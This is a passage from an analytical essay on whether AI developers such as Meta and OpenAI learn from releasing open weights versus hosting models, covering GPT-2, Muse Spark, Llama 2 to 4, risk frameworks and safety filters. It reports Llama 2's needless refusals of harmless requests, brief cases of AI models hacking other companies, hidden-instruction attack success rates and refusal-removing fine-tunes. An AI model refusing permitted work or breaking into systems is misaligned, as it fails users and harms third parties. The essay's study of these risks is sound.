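When a host corrects a model for all its users at once, it uses a power that defenders of open release consider dangerous in itself. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that concentrated power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and wants a variety of assistants for the same reason he wants a varied press. In a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference, he compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the 15th century (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

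Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems. The lawyer example works because a court has a judge and makes the two sides take turns. A hospital under attack has neither protection, and the attacker needs to find only one security hole.

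Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, as when computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. One company's decision sent the faulty GPT-4o update to users, and another's, under a US government directive on Fable 5, cut off users around the world. People running downloaded models would have kept working through both.

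But open release does not guarantee variety. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products rest on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures across all the products built on it. The argument about power is therefore strongest when there are many open models and people adapt them in different ways. The argument also gives a reason to accept less correction, but does not show that correction still happens. So someone could agree with LeCun about concentrated power and still think a series of open releases is not iterative deployment.

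### Permanence as a benefit

Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 letter that many organisations did not want to depend on a provider that could alter their model, change the terms or stop offering it. A clinic, for example, might spend six months checking a chatbot's advice on children's doses. If the clinic runs its own copy, parents will still be using the model it checked next year.

Researchers need permanence even more, because a scientist who reports that a model gives biased answers wants others to be able to repeat the test. Kapoor and colleagues say that companies undermine this by regularly retiring closed models, after which nobody outside the company can check the result. Anyone who has the weights can rerun the experiment ten years later. But studying how a fault arose in training often requires the training data, which developers of open models seldom publish in full.

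Permanence can also help a developer learn from one release to the next. If Meta announced that a new model fixed a fault in Llama 3.1, outsiders could give both models the same questions and compare the answers. They could also run a new test on every earlier model to see when the fault first appeared. A host can run these tests on its private archive, but outsiders have to take its word for the results.

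### What the argument needs

The argument for correction across releases works only if the harm from each model is bounded, including harm from modified versions for as long as copies exist. That is a reasonable assumption for weak models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* values open models for spreading power but cautions that some might enable acute misuse even with safeguards.

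The harm also has to become visible before the developer commits to the next release. Llama 4 came out only nine months after Llama 3.1 405B, and developers settle a model's design well before its launch. Zuckerberg wants quick releases and warns that delaying American models "even by a month" through policy could put the country's lead at risk, although he allows that taking longer may be safer when the lead is large.

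Iterative deployment works only if what people learn from one model helps them predict something about the next. Faults caused by a training method will probably carry over for as long as the developer uses that method, so the Gemma finding could be useful for several generations. A record of what criminals failed to do with a weak model is much less useful for predicting what they could do with a strong one.

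Finally, the developer must be willing to stop releasing models openly. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In 2026 he announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He described this as a check on his own authority, and it could be useful.

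But his theory makes it hard to stop. The same essay says that the most dangerous scenario is one where leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A developer that believes this will see danger in withholding a model as well as in releasing it, and the danger of withholding grows with the model's power. It therefore has the most reason to release a model when a mistake would do the most harm.

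Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Meta published the Muse Spark weights two months later. Meta may have dealt with the cause by then, but the argument relies on incidents like this as warnings. How well the Llama releases met these conditions depends on what Meta changed between them.

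### A sudden jump and a slow harm

Suppose the first four models in a series cannot help a novice plan an attack on a power grid, and the fifth can. The first four releases have taught the developer nothing about this ability. If the developer's tests catch it, the developer can hold the fifth model back, and the argument still holds because the developer was willing to stop. If the tests miss it, everyone gets the ability on the same day. A company that hosted the model on its own servers could miss it too, but could shut the model down after the first attack.

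Narayanan and Kapoor take such jumps seriously, and list the release of an open-weight model among the shocks that can suddenly spread a capability. They propose resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm from any source, for example by helping hospitals secure their computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They recommend promoting open releases "cautiously" and being ready to change course. In their 2026 essay they argue that restrictions would gain at most a few months, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. But they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it. The argument therefore relies on defences that mostly do not exist yet.

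Now suppose the harm is slow. A model has a subtle tendency to write insecure code, and nobody notices for three years. By then the developer has released three successors trained in much the same way, and companies have built the code into thousands of products. The developer can correct its fifth model, and because the releases are permanent, researchers can examine all four earlier models to find out where the tendency began. But each of those releases looked like a success when the developer decided on the next one, so the fault spread for three years before the developer corrected it. A developer that served its models only from its own servers might have been just as slow to notice. Once it noticed, it could have stopped every model it still ran from producing more bad code, but it would have had no more power than the open-weight developer over the code already in use.

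## The middle course of hosting a model first and releasing its weights later

A developer can also host a model first and decide some months later whether to release its weights. While every copy is on its own servers, the developer can find faults, repair them and roll back a bad update. Since only the release is irreversible, it makes sense to gather evidence from hosting before making that decision.

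Hosting a model first and releasing its weights later is a form of staged release, which means widening access in steps. OpenAI tried an earlier form in 2019, releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in passable prose. The company had trained it in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only the smallest that day, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

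Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. People on the forums discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the full model seemed only slightly more credible than the version before it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this rate too low to rely on the detector alone. By November other developers had released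 larger models, and OpenAI said it had completed its planned releases partly to give the field a test case.

Each of the four stages was irreversible. If spammers had started using the 355-million-parameter version in June, OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions but could not have withdrawn that one. Releasing in stages limited how much the company could get wrong at once, but any correction could apply only to later releases.

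OpenAI was also losing control of the later stages. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm at any size, so the lack of misuse is poor evidence that releasing it in stages helped.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

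Meta came closer to the proposal in 2026 because it began with a hosted stage, launching the first Muse Spark in April only on its own servers. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that because no evaluation is exhaustive, Meta also monitored live traffic with automated systems to spot unexpected problems and address them quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How Meta offered it |
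|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Hosted |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Hosted |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Weights published at launch |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Hosted |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Weights published |

Muse Spark Open, the open-weight release of version 1.2, has about twice as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Meta says two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers can run it. Meta gave the model extra safety training before releasing it because open weights carry their own risks.

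Meta hosted the model before releasing its weights, but it announced the release so early that hosting served at most as a final check. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta launched version 1.2 of Muse Spark with no plan to open it, then promised five days later to release the weights. Meta cannot have learned much about the model's use in five days. It did have four months of experience with earlier versions, and it could have broken its promise if it had found something alarming. But a public promise is harder to back out of, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that Meta planned to deliver "in the coming weeks". The wait lasted more than nine weeks, and Meta did not explain it in its launch post.

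By October Meta also had stronger models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company had released version 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) then introduced the company's most capable models three days before Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

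Meta hosts its newest models and releases the weights of an older one. This lag has a safety benefit. Meta had run version 1.3 for six weeks when it released the weights of version 1.2. If version 1.3 had behaved dangerously in that time, engineers could have checked version 1.2 for the same tendency while Meta still held every copy.

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer without hosting the model first. It made Glimmer by distillation, training a small model to imitate the larger Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that a single H100 processor can run Glimmer or do a light form of fine-tuning. It also reports a 28.4% success rate against Glimmer for attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, compared with 25.6% for a similar Gemma model and 40.3% for a Qwen one. Meta may have learned something about Glimmer from hosting the Muse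 models, but a small imitation can have faults that the original lacks. Skipping the hosted stage is easier to defend for a model of this size than for one with 816 billion weights.

### Meta's rules for opening a closed model

Meta wrote rules for this kind of move in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the day before it published its April safety post. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. A model counts as high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of these areas. It counts as critical if even developing it further could do so, or if it would make such a catastrophe possible and no safeguard could prevent that in the planned release. Meta may release a high-risk or critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. The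 company had changed its instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Under the framework, Meta publishes a safety report on each frontier model and updates it promptly if something materially changes the risk. The framework's examples of such changes are a move from a closed to an open release and a major incident. The reports must also include evidence of risks seen in earlier deployments, so Meta has committed in writing to using what it learns from hosting.

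Meta had already re-examined Muse Spark for a smaller change. It tested version 1.1 because people could do more with it than with the first version. Where possible, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* compares the results with those in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which gives the evidence behind the April launch.

The tests also have to match the kind of release. For a hosted model, Meta considers an attacker who can only send requests and tries to use them to get around the model's safeguards. For open weights, it adds an attacker who can retrain the model. Testers therefore train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

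Meta's cybersecurity tests start with puzzles in which the model has to break into a simple system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests show otherwise. A model that scores below that threshold as a hosted service might reach it after fine-tuning.

Meta also takes filters, rate limits and identity checks into account when it assesses a hosted release. None of these restricts someone who has the weights, so the same model could be moderate risk on Meta's servers and high risk as a download. This is a sound reason to decide separately whether to release the weights.

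Some of the rules suit a host much better than a publisher of weights. Once a model reaches one of the risk thresholds, Meta requires safeguards for its whole life, which Meta cannot ensure on other people's computers. Its example standard for biological weapons requires a model above moderate risk to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around refusals. Meta may raise these figures for riskier releases. But if a trick works 60% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding within three tries, and someone running a downloaded copy can keep trying without anyone noticing.

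### The October evaluation and the August break-in

By October Meta had replaced the April framework with one it calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The April rules were Meta's commitments when it began hosting Muse Spark, and the new thresholds may differ. In its launch post, Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open met the new framework's thresholds for release and showed strong safeguards across the risks Meta measured. It put detailed results in a model card that accompanies the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

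People could therefore download the weights before they could read the full report, so a critic who found a gap in the tests could influence only the next release. The April framework allowed this because it called only for a report "in a timely manner".

A hosted period should help a developer learn from events like the August break-in, in which one of Meta's models hacked another company. Chan and Ortutay quote Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development. He pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models hacking other companies and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

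Under the April framework, a major incident was a reason to update the safety report of the model involved. Meta did not mention the break-in when it launched Muse Spark Open. The extra safety training and part of the nine-week wait may have been responses to the break-in, but nothing in the launch post supports either idea. Meta may well have investigated thoroughly in private, but outsiders need to know what it found before they can judge whether it was right to go ahead.

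### What hosted use can reveal

Hosting is especially good at exposing rare faults that come up in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine once in a million conversations. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service that handles ten million conversations will produce about ten cases, and a few complaints may be enough to start an investigation.

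A long period without a fault is also informative. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a fault has not appeared in *n* independent trials, there is 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/*n*. After three million conversations without the fault, the developer can be fairly sure that it occurs less than once in a million conversations. This assumes that the developer would recognise every case and that people will keep using the model in the same way.

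A host can also see how people try to misuse the model and which methods work. If it stores the model's answers before filtering them, it can learn how the model would behave without the filter. This is worth knowing before it publishes the weights, because people can then run the model without a filter.

But people who want to misuse a model know that its host may be watching, and some will wait for the weights. Meta gave more than nine weeks' notice that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Someone planning a serious crime had little reason to risk a logged request in September when they could expect a private copy in October. So a low rate of misuse during the hosted period may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards, especially if the developer has announced the release in advance.

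### Behaviour that appears only after release

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot retrain it, so the developer sees only how its own version behaves. On the day the weights came out, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, including tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A developer can learn very little about a version that someone has trained to write malware from millions of harmless conversations with the original.

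A well-meaning company that fine-tunes a released model on poor-quality advice might accidentally produce the wider misbehaviour that Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced on purpose. Observing how people used the original model while it was hosted would not have revealed this risk.

A developer can get some of this evidence before release by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then inspect the training data, test the altered model and delete it if necessary. Meta tests a model that it offers with such a service against the same retraining attacker as an open release, so this testing would still be useful if the weights were released later. But people who want to remove a model's refusals are unlikely to send their training data to the developer, and some changes to a model's internals are possible only with the weights. To study these cases,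 the developer has to attack its own model, and it may miss methods that others will try.

A smaller difficulty with Muse Spark Open is that Meta gave the model extra safety training, so the version people downloaded differed slightly from the one customers had used. The training probably made the model safer, but it could also have introduced a new fault that the record from hosting would not show.

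The evidence from hosting is therefore strongest on ordinary faults, which the developer least needs to learn about because most users would fix them anyway, and weakest on deliberate misuse of modified copies. Hosting first still improves an open release, since users start with a model that has fewer ordinary faults.

### Choosing what to open

Toh and Jain's multi-tiered proposal would keep the public from downloading the most capable models. Under its April framework, Meta assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, given how it plans to release the model. It distinguishes five levels of access: staff only, vetted outsiders, a small percentage of users, everyone through a hosted product, and anyone through released weights.

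Toh and Jain would keep a model that is very good at hacking off public download, even if its safeguards seemed durable. Meta could publish it if tests persuaded the company that the safeguards would survive retraining. Meta's approach would allow the release of more useful models, but it depends on a judgement about safeguards that could prove wrong after the weights have spread. A limit on capability is cruder but easier for outsiders to check, because they don't have to predict every way of removing a safeguard.

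How a limit on capability applies over time depends on what "most capable" means. If it means the strongest models of the day, each model becomes eligible for release once better ones appear, much as version 1.2 did. If it means having a particular dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, a model with that ability stays closed however old it gets. The second meaning fits the worry about irreversible harm better, because a dangerous ability does not become less dangerous when a competitor builds a stronger model. It could still make sense to move the limit if defences improve.

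A model does not have to go through all five of Meta's levels, and Muse Glimmer went straight to the last. A developer that wanted hosting to count as evidence would have to require it for any model above a certain capability threshold and set a minimum hosting period.

### Delay

Hosting a model first makes people wait for the weights, and some of them cannot use the hosted version in the meantime. A hospital may not be able to send patients' records to Meta, and a researcher who wants to study a model's internal states needs the weights. The wait was about ten weeks for Muse Spark 1.2 and almost nine months for the full GPT-2. During that time, people may adopt a rival's open model. If that model is as capable and has had less testing, the delay has protected nobody. Zuckerberg expressed the same concern when he warned about losing even a month to policy.

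Delaying the release of weights is less of a drawback when a hosted version is available, because most people can use the model while they wait. They also benefit from the delay, because any fault the developer fixes before releasing the weights will not persist in old copies. How much the delay improves safety depends on what the developer and everyone else do with the time.

Ten weeks may also be too short. A slight tendency to write insecure code could easily go unnoticed for longer, and so could abilities that emerge only when people connect the model to new tools. A year of hosting would reveal more, but Meta released version 1.3 only about four weeks after version 1.2, so after a year the weights might interest few people besides researchers. That is partly an advantage for safety, because an old model adds less to what criminals can already do, provided that other developers have not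 released the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime.

### Who decides

The developer usually decides when it has learned enough. Under Meta's April framework, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a release. Wang was chief AI officer while also promoting the Muse models against competitors. The new role of Meta's independent directors partly separates the people who judge a model from the people who build it, but the directors still have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

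A company can also use this freedom to hold back weights for business reasons. Wang cited both performance and security as reasons Meta keeps its best technology closed, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more. Kitson contrasts the decision to keep Muse Wonder closed with Zuckerberg's warnings about competitors that keep their models closed. Supporters of open release may suspect that a company will never release the weights of the models they want most. Those who worry about open release may expect the company to release a model's weights once a rival starts winning its customers.

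European law does little to settle whether a company should release a model's weights. Constantin explains that the AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. A company with a leading model therefore gains little legal relief by opening it, though it may still do so.

A developer could limit its own discretion by stating, before hosting begins, how long hosting will last and which findings would stop it from releasing the weights. It could also let outside testers retrain the model on the developer's servers, and publish the full evaluation a month before the weights so that critics have time to object before the release.

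## What Meta corrected between LLaMA and Llama 4

Meta released five main versions of Llama between February 2023 and April 2025. Each release gave the company a chance to notice a fault, find its cause, make a fix and deliver it. Meta's papers and model cards (the short documents it publishes with a model's weights) show which of these steps it completed.

| Release | Date | Sizes, in billions of weights | Safety work before release |
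|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 | Tests for toxicity and bias, but no safety training |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 | Safety training for the chat versions; more than 350 people attacked drafts |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 | Safety training, attacks by experts, cybersecurity tests |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 | Similar work in more languages, plus two studies with human attackers |
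| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 and 400 | Safety training and risk tests, with few published results |

In the Llama 2 card, which Hugging Face's *llama2 7b chat* reproduces, Meta calls the model "static" and promises future versions "as we improve model safety with community feedback". Meta repeated the promise for Llama 3. This is the weak reading of iterative deployment, since the released copy never changes and users' experience improves only its successor. In the copy of the Llama 4 card that Red Hat distributes, Meta says only that it "may" release future versions.

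### Toxic text in LLaMA

In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers named toxicity and bias as known problems and hoped that releasing the models would help other researchers reduce them.

Llama 2 reduced toxicity, but only in its chat form, which Meta had trained to be a safe assistant. On a standard test, 21.8% of the largest LLaMA's outputs were toxic, compared with 24.6% for the largest Llama 2 base model and 0.01% for the largest chat model. Meta suspected that the base model did badly because of its training data. It had chosen not to filter out toxic text, partly so that people could use the model to detect hate speech. Meta published both forms and warned that the base model needed safety training before anyone used it in a product.

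Meta could probably have made this correction without releasing LLaMA at all. Its own tests had revealed the toxicity, and its own staff and contractors wrote the examples of safe answers that reduced it. Meta also iterated on Llama 2 before releasing it, using drafts that only Meta and its testers had used. More than 350 people tried to provoke harmful answers from successive drafts, a practice called red teaming, and Meta trained later drafts on what they found. Over several rounds, the average number of prompts each tester found per hour that made the smallest model misbehave fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

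### Needless refusals in Llama 2

The clearest lesson Meta took from a release was about Llama 2 refusing harmless requests. Before the release, Meta had found that training the chat model on more safety examples made it refuse more requests that only looked dangerous. This was rare on ordinary prompts, at about one in 2,000, but much more common on a set of 210 prompts that Meta had deliberately written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. Meta released the model anyway and admitted that its safety training sometimes went too far.

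Developers then complained, as Meta (2024) acknowledged when it launched Llama 3. As an example of a question that a model should answer, Meta gave "How do I kill a computer program?", an ordinary question about a frozen program. Testing had found the fault before release, but Meta learned how much it bothered people only after the release.

Meta attributed the problem to language models over-generalising. A model that has learned to refuse "How do I kill my neighbor?" may also refuse other questions that contain the word "kill".

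*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, explains the remedy. For each kind of harmful request, Meta collected "borderline" requests that closely resembled the harmful ones but deserved an answer, and it trained the model on both. It used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the most difficult subjects. It also tracked both how often the model broke a safety rule and how often it refused a harmless request, because either rate alone is easy to lower by refusing everything or answering everything. Meta found the balance harder to strike with small models, and the 8-billion-weight version needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion one to be about as safe.

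Meta wrote that Llama 3 was "significantly less likely" than Llama 2 to refuse harmless requests, but did not give a figure. Ollama's *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024) put Llama 3's false refusals at less than a third of Llama 2's. Ollama, which makes software for running models at home, illustrated the claim with sample conversations. Meta's July paper charts refusal rates, but it compares Llama with unnamed competitors on private tests. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can still compare their refusal rates.

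So all four steps worked for the next model, and they took nine months. This is the best evidence in the series that a developer can learn from an open release. But the fault was unusually easy to correct, because everyone wanted the fix. Even someone who hoped to misuse the model had no reason to turn down a version that refused less.

It was also the sort of fault that users report. A programmer will complain about a silly refusal, but a fraudster has no reason to report that the model wrote a good scam email. Meta also asked users to report risky outputs and licence violations, through a web form and an email address, but these channels work only if someone who objects sees the problem. User feedback may therefore push the developer of an open model towards looser safeguards even when some should be tighter.

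### People who kept Llama 2

Meta fixed Llama 2's refusals of harmless requests in a new model, Llama 3, and did not publish a repaired Llama 2. If a company had built a helpdesk chatbot on Llama 2 and it refused to tell customers how to kill a frozen program, the release of Llama 3 would not have changed the model on the company's server.

The company could switch, since the smallest Llama 3 was only slightly larger than the smallest Llama 2. Switching would take some work, but the company would get a much more capable model. For most users that was probably worth the work, which supports Zuckerberg's point that people move to better models without being forced.

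If the company preferred to keep Llama 2, it could change the chatbot's instructions or fine-tune the model to remove the refusals. An obvious way to fine-tune it would be to train it on Llama 3's better answers. But Meta's Llama 3 licence barred people from using the model's output to improve any language model except Llama 3 and models derived from it. On its face, this stopped users from applying Meta's own fix to Llama 2.

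Other people had already published versions of Llama 2 with the refusals removed. *llama we doing this again*, a commentary on the Llama 2 release, predicted that the model's needless refusals would drive well-meaning users to altered versions, and that overly strict safeguards could make an open model less safe overall. A helpdesk that switched to an altered version to get an answer about frozen programs might also lose the refusals it wanted to keep. Customers of a hosted model may also be annoyed when it refuses too much, but they cannot remove all its safeguards.

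### Insecure code

Meta measured another fault, insecure code suggestions, more carefully but did not remove it. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), its first set of security tests for language models, Meta tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average, they suggested code with a security weakness 30% of the time.

Seven months later, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested Llama 3.1 405B before its release. It produced insecure code in 31% of tests when completing a program and 39% when writing one from instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did only slightly better, at 30% and 35%. The two papers cover different models, so the figures do not show a precise trend, but the fault had clearly persisted. Wan and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to write more insecure code.

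Meta dealt with the fault outside the model by publishing Code Shield, a program that scans code a model has written and recognises about 190 insecure patterns. Meta had already used it with a coding model that it ran for its own staff, and reported that Code Shield had stopped tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions. Meta could count these because it hosted the model.

A separate filter has an advantage over a retrained model because it also works with old copies. Someone still using Llama 2 to write software could add Code Shield without replacing the model. Meta therefore did offer a partial fix for weights it had already released, to anyone who chose to install it.

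### The two studies before Llama 3.1 405B

When Meta launched the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it was still training one with about 400 billion weights. Meta said that after safety tests, it would decide "when, whether, and how" to release that model openly. Two of the tests measured whether the model would help people carry out attacks.

For the cyberattack study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour trying to break into a practice system using the open internet, then an hour on a different system of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on it.

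With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts using the model completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack with or without the model.

Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. That is fair, but results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect. A true improvement of 22% might matter a good deal to a gang with a hundred novices. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But some volunteers were short of time in the second session because the study had run into their meetings, which could have hidden a benefit.

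For chemical and biological weapons, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant science, and others had some training and practical experience. One group of teams used only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run calculations and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers Meta had loaded. Specialists then scored every plan on how the team would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent.

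The teams with Llama did not do significantly better, either overall or when Meta separated the results by model and kind of weapon. Meta judged the risk from release to be low. This comparison was cleaner than the one for cyberattacks, because different people worked with and without the model. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. The study also tested planning on paper, and six hours is far less time than a determined group would spend.

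Neither study used evidence of what people had done with earlier Llama models. Wan and colleagues write that Meta's experience of deploying AI helped them choose which risks to examine, so earlier releases may have influenced that choice, but the findings came entirely from new experiments. Meta had few alternatives, because it had no records of what people did with downloaded copies of Llama 2.

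New experiments can still be good evidence, and in one respect Meta designed its tests well for an open release. To see whether the model could trick people into opening malicious files, the researchers used a version without safety training, similar to what an attacker could make from the weights. Human graders rated its persuasiveness 2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, though language models played the victims.

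The researchers were less demanding when they tested whether Llama could attack a computer by itself. It found open ports but never exploited a weakness. They had not fine-tuned it for the task or built it into a more elaborate agent, and they acknowledged that someone who did so might succeed. By then, Meta could not restrict the copies already downloaded.

### Llama Guard and other separate tools

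Meta's most general safety tool is Llama Guard, a language model that reads a user's request, another model's answer, or both, and classifies them as safe or unsafe. Meta has updated it several times. Llama Guard 3 came out with Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) dates Llama Guard 4 to 29 April 2025, about three weeks after Llama 4.

Llama Guard can block many harmful answers, but it also causes more wrong refusals. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B gives 100 harmful answers in a test and wrongly refuses 100 harmless requests. By Meta's figures for English, checking both requests and answers with Llama Guard 3 would cut the harmful answers to 14 but raise the wrong refusals to 202. Checking only the answers would leave 25 harmful answers and 125 wrong refusals. Many businesses would sensibly prefer to check only the answers. Checking both doubles the wrong refusals, which brings back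 the complaint Meta had worked to fix in Llama 3 and gives users a reason to turn the filter off.

Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces Meta's advice that developers "should deploy" Llama Guard, Code Shield and a third tool, Prompt Guard, with Llama "or other LLMs". Prompt Guard looks for attempts to hijack a model, including instructions hidden in a document or web page. Such attacks succeeded against the 405B model about 22% of the time. In Meta's tests, Prompt Guard caught 71% of the hidden instructions and raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless text.

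These tools don't depend on a particular Llama model, so an updated tool can protect an old model. This is the closest Meta came to patching downloaded copies. For example, a school that runs a Llama 2 tutor could put Llama Guard 4 in front of it and gain protection that did not exist when Meta released the tutor's weights.

But even a large, well-run company may leave the filter out. According to Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E*, Google's hosted Llama 4 service does not use Llama Guard, although its service for earlier Llama versions did. Customers who want Llama Guard have to set it up separately and send their conversations through it. Llama Guard also accepts only 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives Scout's maximum as 10 million. A harmful request deep in a very long document could therefore reach Scout without Llama Guard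 checking it, unless the developer splits the document up.

Wan and colleagues recommended monitoring and Llama Guard for "benevolently hosted" models, whose operators want to prevent misuse. When they judged the risk to people who use applications built on Llama, they assumed that the developers would install the tools.

### The thinner record of Llama 4

Meta published much less about Llama 4. The OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, found a model card for Llama 4 but no research paper. The model comes in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, which each use only 17 billion of their weights at a time.

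Stanford CRFM, a university centre, scores developers on how much they disclose. According to its *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta named the risks it had considered and wrote that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, but it did not publish the results behind that judgement. It also did not name any outside group that had tested the model before release, or report how far its safety training had reduced the risks. Meta may have done this work and kept it private, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether Meta reduced the 405B model's weakness to hidden instructions or its tendency to write insecure code.

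Refusals were still a concern with Llama 4. In its documentation, Meta suggests using a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the developer, to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. A developer can add these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so this kind of fix can reach copies that have already been downloaded, provided the developer reads the documentation.

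Meta also trained Llama 4 on data from its users, though it had stated that Llama 3's training data contained none. The Llama 4 data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, the assistant Meta runs in its own apps. Meta AI was built on Llama, but Meta hosted it, filtered its answers and collected ratings from users. In 2024 Meta had said it would use this feedback to improve "Meta AI and the models".

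Meta had a hosted product, Meta AI, alongside its open releases and may have learned a good deal from it. Training on users' conversations differs from searching them for faults, and Meta did not say which improvements in Llama 4 came from those conversations. But any lessons from Meta AI support hosting rather than open release, even though Meta applied them to open-weight models.

### Who still uses the old versions

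Old copies keep their faults, and how much that matters depends partly on how many people still run them. In 2024 Meta's *Llama 2 Family* page on Hugging Face showed 1.35 million downloads for the smallest chat model and about 4.3 million across six versions. Hugging Face normally shows downloads over the past month, so interest in Llama 2 was still substantial at least several months after its release. Those figures are now about two years old, and Stanford CRFM found that Meta had not disclosed how much people use Llama 4. There is no public count of how many people moved from one Llama to the next.

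Meta has been slow to steer people away from Llama 2, its oldest chat model. In 2026 Meta's developer site listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models and left out Llama 2, but Hugging Face still had a page where anyone could request it by sharing contact details and accepting Meta's licence. Stanford CRFM found no published procedure for retiring Llama models. Meta could still take the page down, though researchers would lose a convenient source for comparisons.

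Even better download figures would not show how many people use a model. One company's servers may add thousands of downloads by fetching the same file every time they restart, while another company may download it once and serve a million customers. Some people never run the model they download, and others get it from a colleague or from one of the many converted copies. For example, ggml-org's *Llama 2 7B GGUF*, a version for ordinary computers, has 350 downloads in a month that are not included in Meta's total.

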